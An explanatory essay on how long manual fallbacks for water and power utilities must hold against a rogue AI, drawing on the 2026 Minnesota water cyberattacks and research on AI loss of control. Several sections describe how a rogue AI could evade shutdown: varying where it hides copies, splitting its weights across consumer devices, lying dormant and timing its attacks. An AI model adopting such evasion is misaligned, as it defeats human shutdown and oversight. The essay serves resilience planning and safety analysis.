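# Whether manual fallbacks must hold indefinitely or only until a rogue AI is shut down

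## What manual fallbacks do and what shutting down a rogue AI involves

A manual fallback is a way of running an essential service by hand, or with non-networked equipment, when its automated control fails or operators no longer trust that control. Water utilities, power companies and telephone networks keep such fallbacks for storms, broken equipment and cyberattacks. Analog resilience is the broader ability of essential services to keep working, at a reduced level, without networked digital control.

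Researchers on AI risk have begun to ask whether manual fallbacks would also work against a rogue AI, an AI system acting outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which uncontrolled AI agents attacked the United States through its computer networks. Many of the players concluded that the country would need backup systems for its critical infrastructure.

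People disagree about how long manual fallbacks would have to last. Some think they need to hold only until someone cuts the power or network connection to the computers running the AI. Others think planners could not set an end date, because copies of the AI would survive the cut or people would take too long to order it.

### How a water works runs, by computer and by hand

Utilities run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, from industrial controls to door locks. In a small water works, a sensor measures the level in the water tower, and a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) starts the well pump when the level drops and stops it when the tower is full. The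 controller also sends its readings over a cable or a cellular link to a screen where an operator, often at another location, can watch the system and change its settings.

Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700, lost this arrangement on 27 July 2026, when a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in the state. A plant operator noticed in the morning that the tower needed water and the well was not pumping. In MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026), the mayor said that the plant had electricity but no controls and that the attackers had turned the well off. Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026) reported that the town could for a time supply only what its tower held, and that it asked residents to use less. The public works crew isolated the affected system, restored a backup and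 restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to the mayor's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

A week after those 90 minutes, Braham had running water, but its plant was still off the internet and a public works department of two people was running it by hand. The mayor said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that nobody could change the treatment without standing inside the building. The Bond Buyer quoted an analyst at the ratings agency Fitch, who saw the switch to manual operation as a likely precaution by people who suspected that the attackers had completely compromised their systems.

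In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 in the same state, the trouble was mostly with sewage. Fourteen lift stations, which pump wastewater, went offline at about 12:30 a.m., and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. The city's public works director recalled in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that the city disconnected its systems from outside networks and switched to manual operation. Extra staff travelled to the towers and lift stations to check that they were running. If nobody had noticed the failure, the sewers could have filled and backed up into basements. Crews reconnected the sites on the Tuesday afternoon, and the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reported no effect on water levels or quality.

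Isolation and manual operation are easy to confuse because they happened at almost the same time in both towns. Isolation means disconnecting operational technology from outside networks while the service keeps running. An isolated plant's controllers can still run its pumps, but the plant loses remote access, vendor support and data exchange with neighbouring utilities, so staff have to do that part of the work themselves. *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with American and other partners, describes how a fictional electricity transmission company might isolate its systems. The company first shuts out remote workers, then stops on-site staff from reaching the controls over the network, then cuts the links between office and control systems, then the less important links between control systems, and finally disconnects its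 vital systems completely.

Fully manual operation goes further, since people take over from the controllers as well. It is needed when the controllers have stopped working, or when an intruder may have altered them before the disconnection. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, the head of a security company, argues against relying on isolation because attackers are often inside well before anyone starts to respond, and disconnection does not remove them. Greatwood has an interest in saying so, since he sells products that work inside the network, but the US guidance he was discussing also calls for operators to plan for intruders who already have a foothold, and to rehearse manual operation in case isolation fails.

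### What a rogue AI needs in order to act

A trained AI system today is a file of numbers called model weights. Anyone who has the file and enough compute (chips and servers) can run the AI, as long as the chips have electricity. To affect a pump in Minnesota, the running AI also needs a network connection to the pump, or a person or machine there to act for it.

Removing each of these needs has a different effect. Without electricity a server stops at once, but the file stays on its disk and will run again when the power returns. Without a network the AI may keep computing in its data centre, but it cannot reach anything outside. Deleting the file leaves any other copies intact.

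Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives a longer list of "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, robots, and the factories that produce equipment. He argues that an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them could be enough for it to survive in one place. The robots and factories matter mainly in the long run, because chips wear out and need replacing. For an attack lasting days or weeks, weights, compute, electricity and a connection would be enough.

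### What "shutting it down" can mean

People who say that a rogue AI could be shut down may mean quite different outcomes, and how long manual fallbacks must last depends on which outcome they mean.

The least demanding way to shut down a rogue AI is to stop its known copies. A developer or data-centre operator ends the programs that run the AI or switches off the machines. If the AI has not copied itself elsewhere, this shuts it down completely. Gruetzemacher puts incidents of this size, up to the disruption of a single data centre, in the lowest of his three classes of response.

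Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading or acting at scale, though copies of it may remain. It can require shutting down groups of data centres or regions of the cloud, and breaking up networks. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class, it extends to the power supply, so a water works that the AI never touched would lose its electricity along with the data centres. The power company would then have to carry out a black start, restarting the grid from a total shutdown with plants that need no outside electricity. Containment can therefore lengthen the period that manual fallbacks have to cover.

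Eradication means removing every copy of a rogue AI that could run again. It is much harder to confirm than containment, because a search that finds nothing may have missed a copy. The particular worry is a pre-positioned copy, meaning a copy of the AI, or access to a system, that was put in place before the attack and left inactive. Human attackers already do this. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that hides in American infrastructure and keeps its access for a possible conflict (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). For AI, this is still hypothetical. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights across many consumer devices and arranges to be reassembled once the emergency measures end.

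He concludes that lifting containment while the AI survives "resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. But he allows recovery to begin while the AI is only contained, and he mentions that a society could stay safe without finding every copy by leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely. For instance, power might come back while networks stayed down. He doubts that any society would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential. The option still matters here because it would leave a water works with electricity, and perhaps with controllers working behind a closed boundary, but without the outside connections it used to rely on.

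### The question as an inequality

A fallback has an endurance: how long it can keep a stated level of service going before people, supplies or equipment give out. The level has to be stated, because a town can ration water for much longer than it can supply everyone as usual. Against the endurance stands the required holding time, which is the time from the loss of automated control until trusted normal service returns. The fallback suffices if

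*endurance > required holding time*

and the required holding time breaks down into stages:

*required holding time = time to detect the AI + time to attribute the attack and decide + time to carry out the cuts + time to find remaining copies + time to restore trusted service − overlap*

The overlap is whatever time the sum counts twice because two stages ran side by side.

The holding time starts when a utility loses its automated control, or when its operators stop trusting that control and disconnect it, not when the AI first escapes. If the AI spends three months preparing, those months don't count toward the holding time, although the preparation may add a good deal to it later by leaving more behind to find. If the developer noticed the escape before the attack began, the detection stage adds no time. The holding time starts separately for each utility, so one that disconnects early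 as a precaution starts using up its endurance early.

The sum shows that, even on the optimistic view, manual fallbacks have to last beyond the AI's shutdown. If the authorities disconnect every relevant data centre within an hour of deciding to, but the utilities then need two months to rebuild their controllers, the fallbacks have to last for those two months.

Every term in the sum is open to dispute, beginning with detection. An attack on water and power is hard to miss, and Gruetzemacher suggests that the most catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. But the operator in Braham saw a well that would not pump, and could not tell from that whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI had stopped it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that current detection methods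 rely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and that models may behave differently in a test than in use.

Attribution and decision form a single stage because the RAND players could hardly do one without the other. Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. At first the players knew only that a massive cyberattack was under way; about one week later in game time, they learned that AI agents were behind it. The script set that interval, so it doesn't measure how long attribution would take. The responses players favoured against China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible with one another, which gives a government a reason to wait until it knows which of them it faces. Somani and colleagues add that there is no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

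Whether the cuts would work depends on where the AI is running. As Gruetzemacher says, disconnecting data centres relies on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can reach. That would not be true of a system that had spread to consumer devices or to another country. The two views differ most on the search for remaining copies. If every copy must be eradicated, it may be impossible to tell when the search is over, in which case there is no upper limit on how long the fallbacks must hold. If normal service can resume once the AI is contained, the search can continue in the background without adding to that time.

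Utilities repair things all the time, but restoration is harder because they must be able to trust the restored systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to rebuild vital systems completely when the usual backups are missing or an intruder may have tampered with them. It also sets a target of three months for running in isolation. The joint guide of 2026 warns that in a crisis utilities would compete for the same vendors, spare supplies and incident responders, so a repair that one town could finish in a day could take much longer when hundreds of towns need it at once.

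How far the stages overlap may matter as much as how long each one takes. In Minnesota they overlapped a great deal. Braham restarted its plant in 90 minutes, while two weeks later, McLaughlin reported, the US government had still not officially said who was responsible. The town did not need to know, because the attackers in this wave targeted controllers that were exposed to the internet and often still had their factory passwords, and a crew can fix those weaknesses without identifying the attacker. Utilities would be much less free to recover this way if a rogue AI were still running elsewhere and looking for ways in. They could rebuild on isolated networks while others hunted for the AI, but they could not safely reconnect until the hunt had succeeded or the AI had at least been contained.

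No rogue AI has yet attacked essential services in this way, so nobody has observed a complete holding time. The available evidence covers only parts of it. Cyberattacks by people show how operators notice a loss of control and how long they take to trust their systems again. Blackouts show how a grid restarts and what runs out first while it is down. Exercises such as RAND's give some idea of how officials would decide, although the players know they are in a game. The AI incidents of 2026, in which systems acted outside the limits their developers had set, provide some evidence about detection and response speed, though none forced a town to run its water or power manually.

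## The case that fallbacks only need to buy time

People who think manual fallbacks only need to buy time point out that a water works that loses its controllers can still pump water from its well if someone knows how to start the pump by hand, but an AI that loses its servers can't run. If governments and power companies can shut down the servers before towns run out of staff and supplies, the fallbacks only have to last until then, even if nobody can say in advance when that will be.

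### From chips to an end date

The first step in the argument is that a rogue AI would probably have to run many copies of itself in parallel to attack many utilities at once and keep adapting as defenders respond, and every copy needs chips. Running a single copy takes far less compute than training the model, so this step is more convincing for an attack on a whole country than for one on a single town.

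Most of the chips suited to this work sit in data centres, which are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), outsiders could probably use a data centre's electricity consumption, and perhaps thermal images, to tell whether its chips have power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states, compares clusters of data centres to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. If a foreign military could draw up such a list, a government should be able to list the data centres on its own soil.

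*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that authorities need to know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. The paper sees no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but it gives its lowest readiness rating to location tracking built into the chips. It calls for international tracking of hardware to begin soon because tracking will only get harder.

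A data centre also needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and staff, and the people who supply them could stop. The simplest emergency measure in *Mechanisms to Verify* is to unplug the whole building from its main and backup power. An operator could also unplug only the AI chips and leave the other machines running, which would matter a great deal if, say, a hospital's records were in the same building. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify* advises against housing AI chips alongside other important computing.

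Being able to cut the power is different from having the authority to order it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, distinguishes six layers at which someone could halt an AI system, and finds no legal instrument in force that covers three of them: the servers, the chips and the power supply. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act includes shutdown among its four measures, but it does not cover those three layers either. An operator that agrees its AI is dangerous can shut it down without any statute. But if the operator refuses, or the power company fears being sued, a government may have to work out its authority during the attack.

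If all of these steps hold, a leftover copy would have too little compute to resume the attack at scale, and the search for it drops out of the required holding time. That leaves detection, decision, the cuts and the repairs, all of which come to an end. Suppose, purely for illustration, that officials take ten days to recognise the AI and agree to act, the cuts take two days, and utilities then need six weeks to rebuild their controls. The total is 54 days. A utility that could hold for three months, which is Australia's target for running in isolation, would have about five weeks to spare. (Fully manual running is harder on staff than isolation, so the margin may be smaller than it looks.)

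### Whether wrecking the grid would hurt the AI too

Supporters of this view can add that delay helps people more than it helps a rogue AI. The grid that an AI might black out to harm people also powers the data centres it runs in. Backup generators would keep those data centres running for a while, but someone would have to deliver more fuel.

The most extreme case is a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. An essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, responds that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that keeps it running. People run the power plants and make and fit replacements for the countless parts that break. GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, last about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on one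 of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge involved is in engineers' heads and is passed on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

The obvious objection is that a very capable AI could work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but says it could not be confident without practising, and people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one hiding its aims. The AI could also try to persuade or coerce the people who have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of all of them, and they are spread around the world. Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts concedes that the argument fails for an AI without long-term goals, though such an AI would also have less reason to seize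 power. It remains possible that an AI would destroy both people and itself.

Researchers at RAND arrived at a similar condition by asking whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, and concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial collapse, and killing them would take further action. A summary of the RAND report on the news site The Sociable applies this to a pandemic, in which the people who maintain the AI's machines would no longer be available, and adds that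 an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world.

Causing extinction is much harder than cutting off a country's water, however. To cut off the water, an AI would only have to outlast the towns' fallbacks.

Critics of the dependence argument also think it exaggerates what an AI would need. They say an AI could rebuild from one working site, without keeping the whole economy going. Solar panels keep producing electricity with nobody around, and hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run unattended for weeks or months. A data centre might have its own power station, and an AI that planned ahead could stockpile energy and parts. The critics add that an AI's dependence on people shrinks every year as solar power spreads and more work is automated. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay agrees that an AI would need people for longer than zero days but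 asks how much longer, and thinks the essay misses obvious ways around many of the obstacles.

As of 2026, this reply still looks weak on rebuilding. Barnett and colleagues note that a few dozen plants make most advanced AI chips, and they think a worldwide halt to production is feasible because those plants are so expensive, large and fragile. An AI with one surviving site would have to reproduce that industry or make do with the chips it had. Better software would not be enough, because the AI would also need robots that could do the work of experienced technicians in many trades. That seems well beyond present robots, although this judgement rests on how chips are made. A trial of an unattended power station or chip plant would be much better evidence.

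The reply is stronger on mere survival, which is what matters for a fallback. If GPUs last five to seven years and a data centre's chips are of evenly mixed ages, only about 4 to 5 per cent of them would reach the end of their lives in three months. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. Most chips would then be fairly new, so the true share is probably lower, and no town could wait for the chips to wear out. A lack of electricity could stop an AI before a fallback ran out, but the AI's own attack might not cut off its power. It could black out a region selectively and spare the lines that fed its data centres, or attack water and communications and leave the grid alone.

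The dependence argument therefore mainly casts doubt on the idea that an AI with long-term goals would destroy everything at once. It gives much less reason to think that an attack would end on its own. People would still have to cut the supply deliberately, so the buy-time view depends on whether they could and would do so.

It is also debatable whether delay helps people or the AI. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that once people have lost control, an AI need not hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This assumes that the loss of control is permanent, which the buy-time view denies. But a weaker version of the point is hard to dismiss. An AI that nobody has noticed loses little by waiting until it is prepared to attack. Delay may start to help people only once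 the attack has begun and they know there is an AI to switch off.

### What has to be true for a shutdown to work

In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward, technically, if the systems are contained to data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, so this concession is notable. But they also want governments to build the means to halt AI development, which gives them some reason to present a halt as feasible. Their claim is a judgement, not the result of a trial shutdown. They doubt that anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely over personal computers, and say that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible. They give their highest readiness rating to monitoring or restricting compute at data centres, and their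 lowest to doing so with consumer machines.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list three assumptions behind the claim that someone could just switch the AI off: that people can identify the danger in time, that it is confined to components they can reach, and that they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They think these conditions can hold, particularly where a system has clear boundaries and people have tested the shutdown procedure. The conditions become harder to meet when a problem develops gradually, when several components contribute to it, or when essential services need the system to keep running.

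For a town running its water by hand, "in time" means roughly that detection and decision together take no longer than the fallback's endurance minus the time for the cuts and the repairs. With the invented figures above and an endurance of 90 days, that leaves 46 days to recognise the AI and agree to act. Officials would not need to understand everything by then, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can work on warning signs alone. Gruetzemacher wants "circuit breakers" of this kind, like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, but mainly for accidents in which AI systems interact badly. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for shutting down power on a large scale, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

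Whether the AI is still localised depends largely on when people catch it. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window in which a capable AI has escaped its developers but has not yet spread or built up spare infrastructure, so it still relies on servers people can identify. The buy-time argument is strongest in this window. It is also stronger against an AI of moderate ability. *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI* calls a kill switch potentially invaluable against a lesser AI, but grants that a superintelligence could probably prevent people from pressing it. Authorities could try to keep the window open longer through strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms, which Barnett and colleagues suggest to make it harder for an AI to rent computers or hire people. If the AI spreads to machines the authorities can't reach,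 this version of the argument no longer applies.

Besides buying time, manual fallbacks reduce the risk that a shutdown will do more harm than the AI it is meant to stop. Gruetzemacher expects a widespread emergency power shutdown to affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He says a government should order one only if the threat is worse than this near-certain harm, which is a very high threshold. If towns can keep water flowing and hospitals open without the grid, a shutdown does less harm and the threshold is lower. Leaders would then be more likely to order one, he argues, and an AI that could foresee this would have less reason to attack.

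Fallbacks that last longer might also shorten the time they need to hold, because officials who trust them would hesitate less to order a shutdown. This is plausible, but it depends on how leaders would behave, and the effect could be the opposite. A government whose towns were coping by hand might wait another week for better evidence. Agreeing beforehand on what should trigger a shutdown might prevent this delay, though someone would still have to judge whether the trigger had been met.

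Meeting all of these conditions would stop the AI but not undo what it had already done. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. In a water works, any controller programs the AI had altered would stay altered after its servers were shut down. *The Law of Stop* likewise notes that cutting the power leaves effects outside the data centre untouched and may corrupt the logs. Investigators would want those logs to find out which utilities the AI had entered. A sudden cut could therefore end the attack sooner but slow the repairs, so it might be sensible to spend an hour copying records first, if the attack allowed it.

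### Switching to weaker AI instead of to nothing

As businesses and public services hand more work to AI, turning off dangerous systems becomes more disruptive. Under a proposal known as "safe fallback", AI companies would need a tested plan for each important use of an AI system. The plan would cover taking the system offline quickly and moving the work to a weaker but more trustworthy AI model, or to software without AI. The proposal compares this to the rule that hospitals must have backup power, though people might trigger the fallback on purpose, while the main system still seemed to its users to be working well.

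In the proposal's example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch one. OpenAI notifies its customers and immediately redirects their requests to the older GPT-4, adjusting the instructions to suit it. The company puts human security experts on call because the older model will miss more. OpenAI restores the newer model once it has analysed the threat and fixed the problem. The models are now dated, but the procedure does not depend on them. The proposal was partly a response to a fault in early 2024, when GPT-4 began to produce nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. A delay that long is much less tolerable for a service people depend on than for a chatbot.

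Safe fallback could make a rogue AI attack easier to endure in two ways. Developers could withdraw a dangerous model without cutting off everyone who relied on it, so they might do it sooner. Utilities could also keep some computer help during the emergency. A trusted model might plan a crew's rounds of dozens of pumping stations, or help engineers compare a controller's program with a clean copy. With that help, a small staff could hold out longer and might finish repairs earlier.

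A weaker AI model would do little for a plant whose problem lies in the basic controls. It would not have restarted the well in Braham. It also needs its own compute. If it runs in the same data centres as the dangerous model, cutting the power stops both. If utilities can reach it only over the internet, they lose access when the networks go down. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that fallback capacity must be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. For a water utility, that would probably mean a small model on a local machine, installed from a copy that predates the rogue AI and kept off the network until someone needs it.

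Trust is the harder problem, because a weaker model is easier to test and less likely to be capable of escaping, but may also be easier for a stronger AI to deceive or tamper with. The proposal suggests weaker, trustworthy models as a first answer, but leaves open what each service should fall back to. Until someone has tested such models under attack, a utility would be wise to use them to help the people running its pumps, and to keep enough people to run the pumps without them.

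## The case that no end date can be planned for

The buy-time view depends on the authorities reaching nearly all the compute a rogue AI could use. Critics doubt that they could, or that anyone would know when they had. If the critics are right, a town pumping water by hand could not set a date when it would be safe to stop.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden give several reasons why unplugging a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might fail. It could spread copies of itself across the internet, leaving no central switch. It could hide until it was too late, or run so much infrastructure by then that shutting it down would disrupt civilisation. The professors present these as possibilities and concede that people might still manage to disable it. The argument that fallbacks can have no planned end date also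 applies to a less capable AI, if it could keep one copy hidden and later find enough compute to attack again.

### One copy against all of them

Defenders have to find every copy of the AI to shut it down. Suppose they have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy. If there are 100 copies, and finding one doesn't change the odds of finding the others, their chance of finding them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With 500 copies it is less than 1 per cent.

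These figures assume the copies are hidden independently. If the AI hid them all in the same way, one discovery would show investigators where to look for the rest, and their chance of finding everything would be much closer to 99 per cent. So an AI that expected a search would have good reason to vary its hiding places, with some copies on rented servers, some abroad and some on personal devices.

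Investigators would also struggle to know when they had finished. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a copy of the AI remains, and they run a search that would find one nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy remains falls to about 9 per cent. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, it falls to about 1 per cent. It seems, then, that a government could decide how much doubt to accept and estimate how long it would take to reach that level.

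Nobody would know how good the search for surviving copies was. An AI that had designed its hiding places with that search in mind might escape it nearly every time, and then finding nothing would be little evidence that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably stay quiet, and that officials would be very tempted to restore what they had shut down. If a copy came back later, it might also have learned from the failed attempt.

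### Choosing the moment

A rogue AI could also choose when to attack. It could wait for a freezing week in January, or for a storm that had already sent every spare crew out to mend power lines. Planners can prepare for bad weather, but an attack could be deliberately timed for a week when a town is short of staff, while a storm would coincide with one only by chance.

Fallbacks may also weaken over time, as utilities replace old equipment and the people who have run a plant without computers retire. If an AI waits ten years, towns may not be able to hold out for as long as they can today. Gruetzemacher describes a related danger that doesn't require a hostile AI. In what he calls "slow capture", institutions come to depend on AI over many years, human competence withers, and people gradually lose any real control.

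A fallback that comfortably outlasts one attack could also fail in a second, even if nothing has gone wrong. In the invented example used earlier, a town that could hold for 90 days needed 54, which leaves it 36. If it regains one day for every two days of normal service, as it restocks and its staff recover, it would have 51 days in hand when a second attack came 30 days later. That is three fewer than it would need if the second attack lasted as long as the first.

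Being able to choose when to act is an advantage for the AI, but waiting has disadvantages too. If a hidden system ran a 5 per cent risk of discovery each month, it would have only about a 29 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years. An inactive file would be harder to notice than a running system, but it couldn't adapt while it waited, and defenders would meanwhile get more capable AI models. Gruetzemacher thinks that an AI that knows its developer will soon replace it may take large risks and act early. This applies mainly to a system still under its developer's control, since an escaped copy would not face replacement.

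### Are insurgents a good comparison?

People who doubt that anyone could eradicate a rogue AI often point to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which can survive enormous efforts to destroy them. Such groups may split into cells that know little about one another, so losing one doesn't expose the others. Copies of an AI could organise themselves the same way, and this wouldn't obviously take superhuman ability.

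The history of insurgencies is less encouraging for insurgents than this suggests. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki studied 89 of them for RAND in *How Insurgencies End* (2010). The median insurgency lasted ten years. The longer the fighting went on, the more likely the government was to win, although the relationship was weak. Connable and Libicki reject the idea that insurgents can win simply by surviving.

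Terrorist groups also end more often than their reputation suggests. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, found that among groups since 1968, 43 per cent of endings came when a group joined the political process, and 40 per cent when police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Military force was seldom the main reason. Their claim that all terrorist groups eventually end goes further than their data, because only about 62 per cent had ended so far, according to Jones's (2008) testimony to the US Congress.

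In one important respect, an AI would be easier to cut off from supplies than an insurgency, because a large model needs specialised chips and steady electricity, while people can live almost anywhere there is food and water. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so one running copy would need at least 16 such servers. Smaller models need far less, but they would probably be less capable of attacking a whole country.

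Insurgents come closest to this kind of dependence when they rely on a foreign government. In RAND's insurgency data, groups with a state sponsor won about two conflicts for every one they lost, while groups whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost. RAND cautions that these are correlations, but they suggest that an opponent who relies on outside supplies is vulnerable. RAND also found that insurgencies rarely survive without some sanctuary. An AI might find one in a country that refused to help with the search, or with companies that rent out servers and do little to check their customers.

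In other respects an AI would be harder to eliminate. An inactive copy needs only disk space, not chips or electricity. Human groups can also go quiet (Peru's Shining Path guerrillas re-emerged after their apparent defeat), but their members age, quarrel and inform on one another. Identical copies would have no irreplaceable leader to arrest. Terrorist groups have most often ended through a political bargain, but it is unclear whether a government could strike one with a rogue AI or trust it to keep its side.

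The authorities would also have less evidence for judging whether they had won. Governments fighting insurgents watch for desertions, defections and a growing number of reports from civilians. Civilians might report a suspicious room full of servers, but copies of an AI would probably not desert. Connable and Libicki found that even when the opponents are human, an insurgency can effectively be over for several years before either side realises it.

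The comparison with insurgencies therefore gives some support to the claim that eradicating a rogue AI could take years and be impossible to confirm, but much less to the idea that essential services would have to run by hand all that time. Governments have lived with surviving insurgents for decades while power stations and waterworks in much of the country ran normally. They had to stay ready for further attacks, but they could restore normal service between them.

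### What "indefinitely" could mean

People who say that manual fallbacks must hold indefinitely could mean that towns must give up digital control for good, stay able to return to manual operation repeatedly, or run by hand until they have rebuilt digital systems they can trust.

Giving up digital control permanently would make sense only if any controller a town installed would eventually fall under the AI's influence. A surviving copy of the AI could influence a controller only if it had a way to reach it. A utility could buy new controllers, load them with software that predates the attack, and keep them off outside networks. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing a whole society's network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone.

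There might be no trustworthy controller to install if the AI had tampered with the factories or software companies that supply the replacements, or could reliably persuade staff to plug a cable back in. But an AI would have to be far more powerful to do this than merely to survive, and the argument from surviving copies gives no reason to think such an AI would exist.

The argument is much stronger as a case for keeping the ability to return to manual operation. If a copy of the AI might remain and attack at any time, a town can't sell its portable pumps or stop training its crews once the emergency is over. It has to stay ready indefinitely, even though each period of manual operation ends. Its stocks would have to last through an attack and be replenished between attacks.

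Official advice on human attackers already leans this way. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ, says operators should be ready to isolate their systems, both to contain incidents and to rebuild safely. The US cyber agency CISA wants operators to rehearse manual operation and, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, to plan for running in isolation for weeks to months. This advice does not imply that a utility should stay isolated until the threat from hackers ends.

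If manual fallbacks must hold until the rebuild is finished, the wait would end, but nobody could name the date in advance. A surviving copy of the AI might get back in and spoil the work. Suppose a rebuild takes six weeks, and each attempt has a one-in-four chance of the AI re-entering and forcing the utility to start again. The work would take eight weeks on average. But one utility in 16 would fail on its first two attempts and need at least 18 weeks, which is longer than the Australian Signals Directorate's three-month target for isolation.

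A planner with figures like these could plan for fallbacks to last long enough in most cases and accept some risk in the rest, much as engineers build flood defences without knowing the date of the next flood. For a rogue AI, though, nobody has a record from which to work out the one-in-four chance, and the true chance could be much higher against an opponent that adapts. So there is a reasonable case for a generous margin, and for a plan, such as rationing, in case the margin runs out.

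### A view on which it depends on the incident

Under Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, there may be no single answer. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Most of his framework follows from treating "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate cases.

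Where people could regain control at extreme cost, he wants a plan for containing the AI, then dealing with any remaining threat, then recovering. Where they could not regain control, a response plan would be useless by definition, and only resilience built beforehand would help. That resilience might make it possible to regain control, though still at extreme cost.

Gruetzemacher then divides the recoverable incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, no AI is trying to defeat its operators, so his proposed circuit breakers could stop it by cutting the connections between AI systems. He suggests restarting the systems in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to full operation. He gives no durations, but a fallback for this kind of incident might need to last only hours or days, plus the time for any repairs.

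In an adversarial incident the AI works against the response, so he wants each emergency measure to stay in place until checks confirm that the threat is gone. How hard the threat would be to remove depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A weak system with little foothold is a nuisance. A swarm of modest systems spread over cloud servers and consumer devices could be very difficult to eradicate. The worst case is a capable AI that is already deeply embedded, may control money or physical assets, and has prepared for attempts to contain it.

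The swarm is probably the best example for the view that no end date exists, because it could linger for years. It is a weaker example of a threat that could keep a whole country's water systems out of action for that long. A town facing such a swarm would mostly need secure controllers and the ability to return to manual operation when one failed. The capable, embedded AI is more frightening, but it might defeat a fallback of any length. Gruetzemacher also accepts that recovery can begin while an AI survives in a contained state, so even an adversarial incident need not keep towns on manual operation until the last copy is gone.

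Gruetzemacher's categories are more useful than a single holding time for every incident, but they have a serious weakness as a guide for utilities, which have to buy pumps and train staff before they know what kind of incident they will face. They may not know during the incident either. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, and he admits that accidental behaviour by deeply embedded AI systems could look like a deliberate attack. His categories would help a government decide when to lift emergency measures more than they would help a water manager decide how much chlorine to store.

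### If neither a short nor a long fallback would be enough

Some people draw a bleaker conclusion from the same premises. They argue that if a sufficiently capable AI could hide its copies, choose when to act and outthink every response, it would defeat a three-year fallback as surely as a three-month one. They therefore think the priority should be to prevent anyone from building such an AI.

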